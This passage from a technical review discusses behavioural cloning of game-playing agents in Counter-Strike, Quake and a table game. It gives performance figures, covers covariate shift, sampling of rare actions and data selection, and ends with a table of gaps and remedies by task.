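A clone can play a complex game quite well if players can recover from mistakes. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained a network to play a shooting game from screen images. They recorded 95 hours of other people's play on public servers and estimated the players' actions from changes in the game. They then trained the network further on 3.3 hours of play by a strong player, with the true actions recorded.

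In deathmatch mode, a player scores by eliminating opponents and, after dying, reappears at a random place on the map. A player who makes a bad decision therefore loses a few seconds instead of the whole game. The figures below are eliminations per minute.

| Player | Against medium bots | Against people |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 3.72 | 1.43 |
| Game's medium bot | 2.41 | not tested |
| Casual human player | 3.51 | 1.64 |
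| Strong human player | 7.80 | 4.27 |

The clone still navigated badly in a part of the map that people rarely visited, and about once every ten minutes it got into a position it couldn't recover from. On three new maps it made only 0.19 to 0.46 eliminations per minute, which rose to between 0.71 and 1.04 after ten minutes of demonstrations on each map.

Some necessary actions were also rare. The network seldom gave reloading, jumping or firing a probability above 0.5, so Pearce and Zhu sampled these three actions from their probabilities. They didn't sample movement or aim, because doing so made the play jerky. Sampling only some actions avoids having to choose one level of randomness for the whole policy, but someone has to know which actions to sample.

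More data didn't always help. A network trained only on the 28% of recordings that showed play with one rifle did better with that rifle than a network trained on all the recordings. Using fewer of the sequences without an elimination also helped. Selecting examples this way brought some information about the reward into cloning.

Later work on the same game includes *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024). Other successors, such as *Pixels to Play* and NitroGen, train one model on many games. In *Cortex*, Malyshau (2026) compared these two models with a smaller network he trained on 475 hours of *Quake*. In *Quake*'s first level, the player has to open a door, press a button, get past a gate and find the exit while fighting enemies.

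Malyshau ran his policy 40 times for two minutes each. It got past the door, the button room and the gate every time and eliminated at least one enemy in 38 runs, but it never finished the level. It would therefore look competent if judged by eliminations but score zero on a reward for finishing. The larger models, run five times each, also never finished and usually made less progress, although differences in their controls make the comparison rough.

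Malyshau's policy sampled its key presses and clicks, so its failures did not come from always taking the most likely action. Longer training and information about past actions improved its results on recorded data but did not consistently improve its play. Malyshau considers the failures consistent with covariate shift and suggests collecting corrections.

*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) found clearer signs of covariate shift in a table game in which players move pegs to knock a ball into a goal. A clone trained on 80,000 steps of human play followed the ball, but its peg ended up along the walls, where the human players' pegs did not go. Other clones were trained on between 80,000 and 5 million steps of synthetic data. The largest dataset produced more contact with the ball, but at every size the clones' goal difference stayed about 0.015 per episode below the expert's. All the clones were trained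 with an entropy bonus, which evidently wasn't enough to close the gap.

### Gaps and remedies by task

The table lists these tasks and a few from earlier sections. "No direct evidence" means no experiment described here tested the point. Only the simulated kitchen tasks have a measured comparison between more and less spread-out clones.

| Task | Gap | How it appears | Does a more spread-out policy help? | Remedy shown to work |
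|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-and-door grid | No recovery from a missed pick-up | Robot reaches the door without the key (worked example) | No direct evidence for clones | No direct evidence for clones |
| Block stacking | Probably states after the clone's own errors | 65% success with two blocks, 1% with three | No direct evidence | Cloning loss during reinforcement learning |
| Lifting a banana | Half the starting positions missing | Success about 31 points lower | No direct evidence | Reinforcement learning, in part |
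| Simulated kitchen tasks | Few demonstrations | Little improvement from practice | Yes, 63% success against 36% after 2,000 rollouts | PostBC, from Wagenmaker and colleagues |
| *Minecraft* tools | Action hard to time | Makes a crafting table but rarely places it | No direct evidence; the policy already sampled | Hard-coded crafting |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Early rooms missing from initial training | Forgets later rooms during practice | No direct evidence | Replay |
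| *NetHack* | Small cloning errors | Rarely leaves the first level; ordinary fine-tuning makes it worse | No direct evidence | Kickstarting; replay to a lesser extent |
| *Counter-Strike*, rare actions | Reloading, jumping and firing are uncommon | These actions are seldom the most likely choice | Yes for these actions, no for movement | Sampling only these actions |
| *Counter-Strike*, new maps | Maps missing from the data | Few eliminations | No direct evidence | Ten minutes of demonstrations per map |
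| *Quake* | Probably states off the usual route | Finishes none of 40 runs | No direct evidence; the policy already sampled | None |
| Table game | Positions along the walls | Peg drifts to the walls | No direct evidence; every clone had an entropy bonus | None; 60 times more data did not help |
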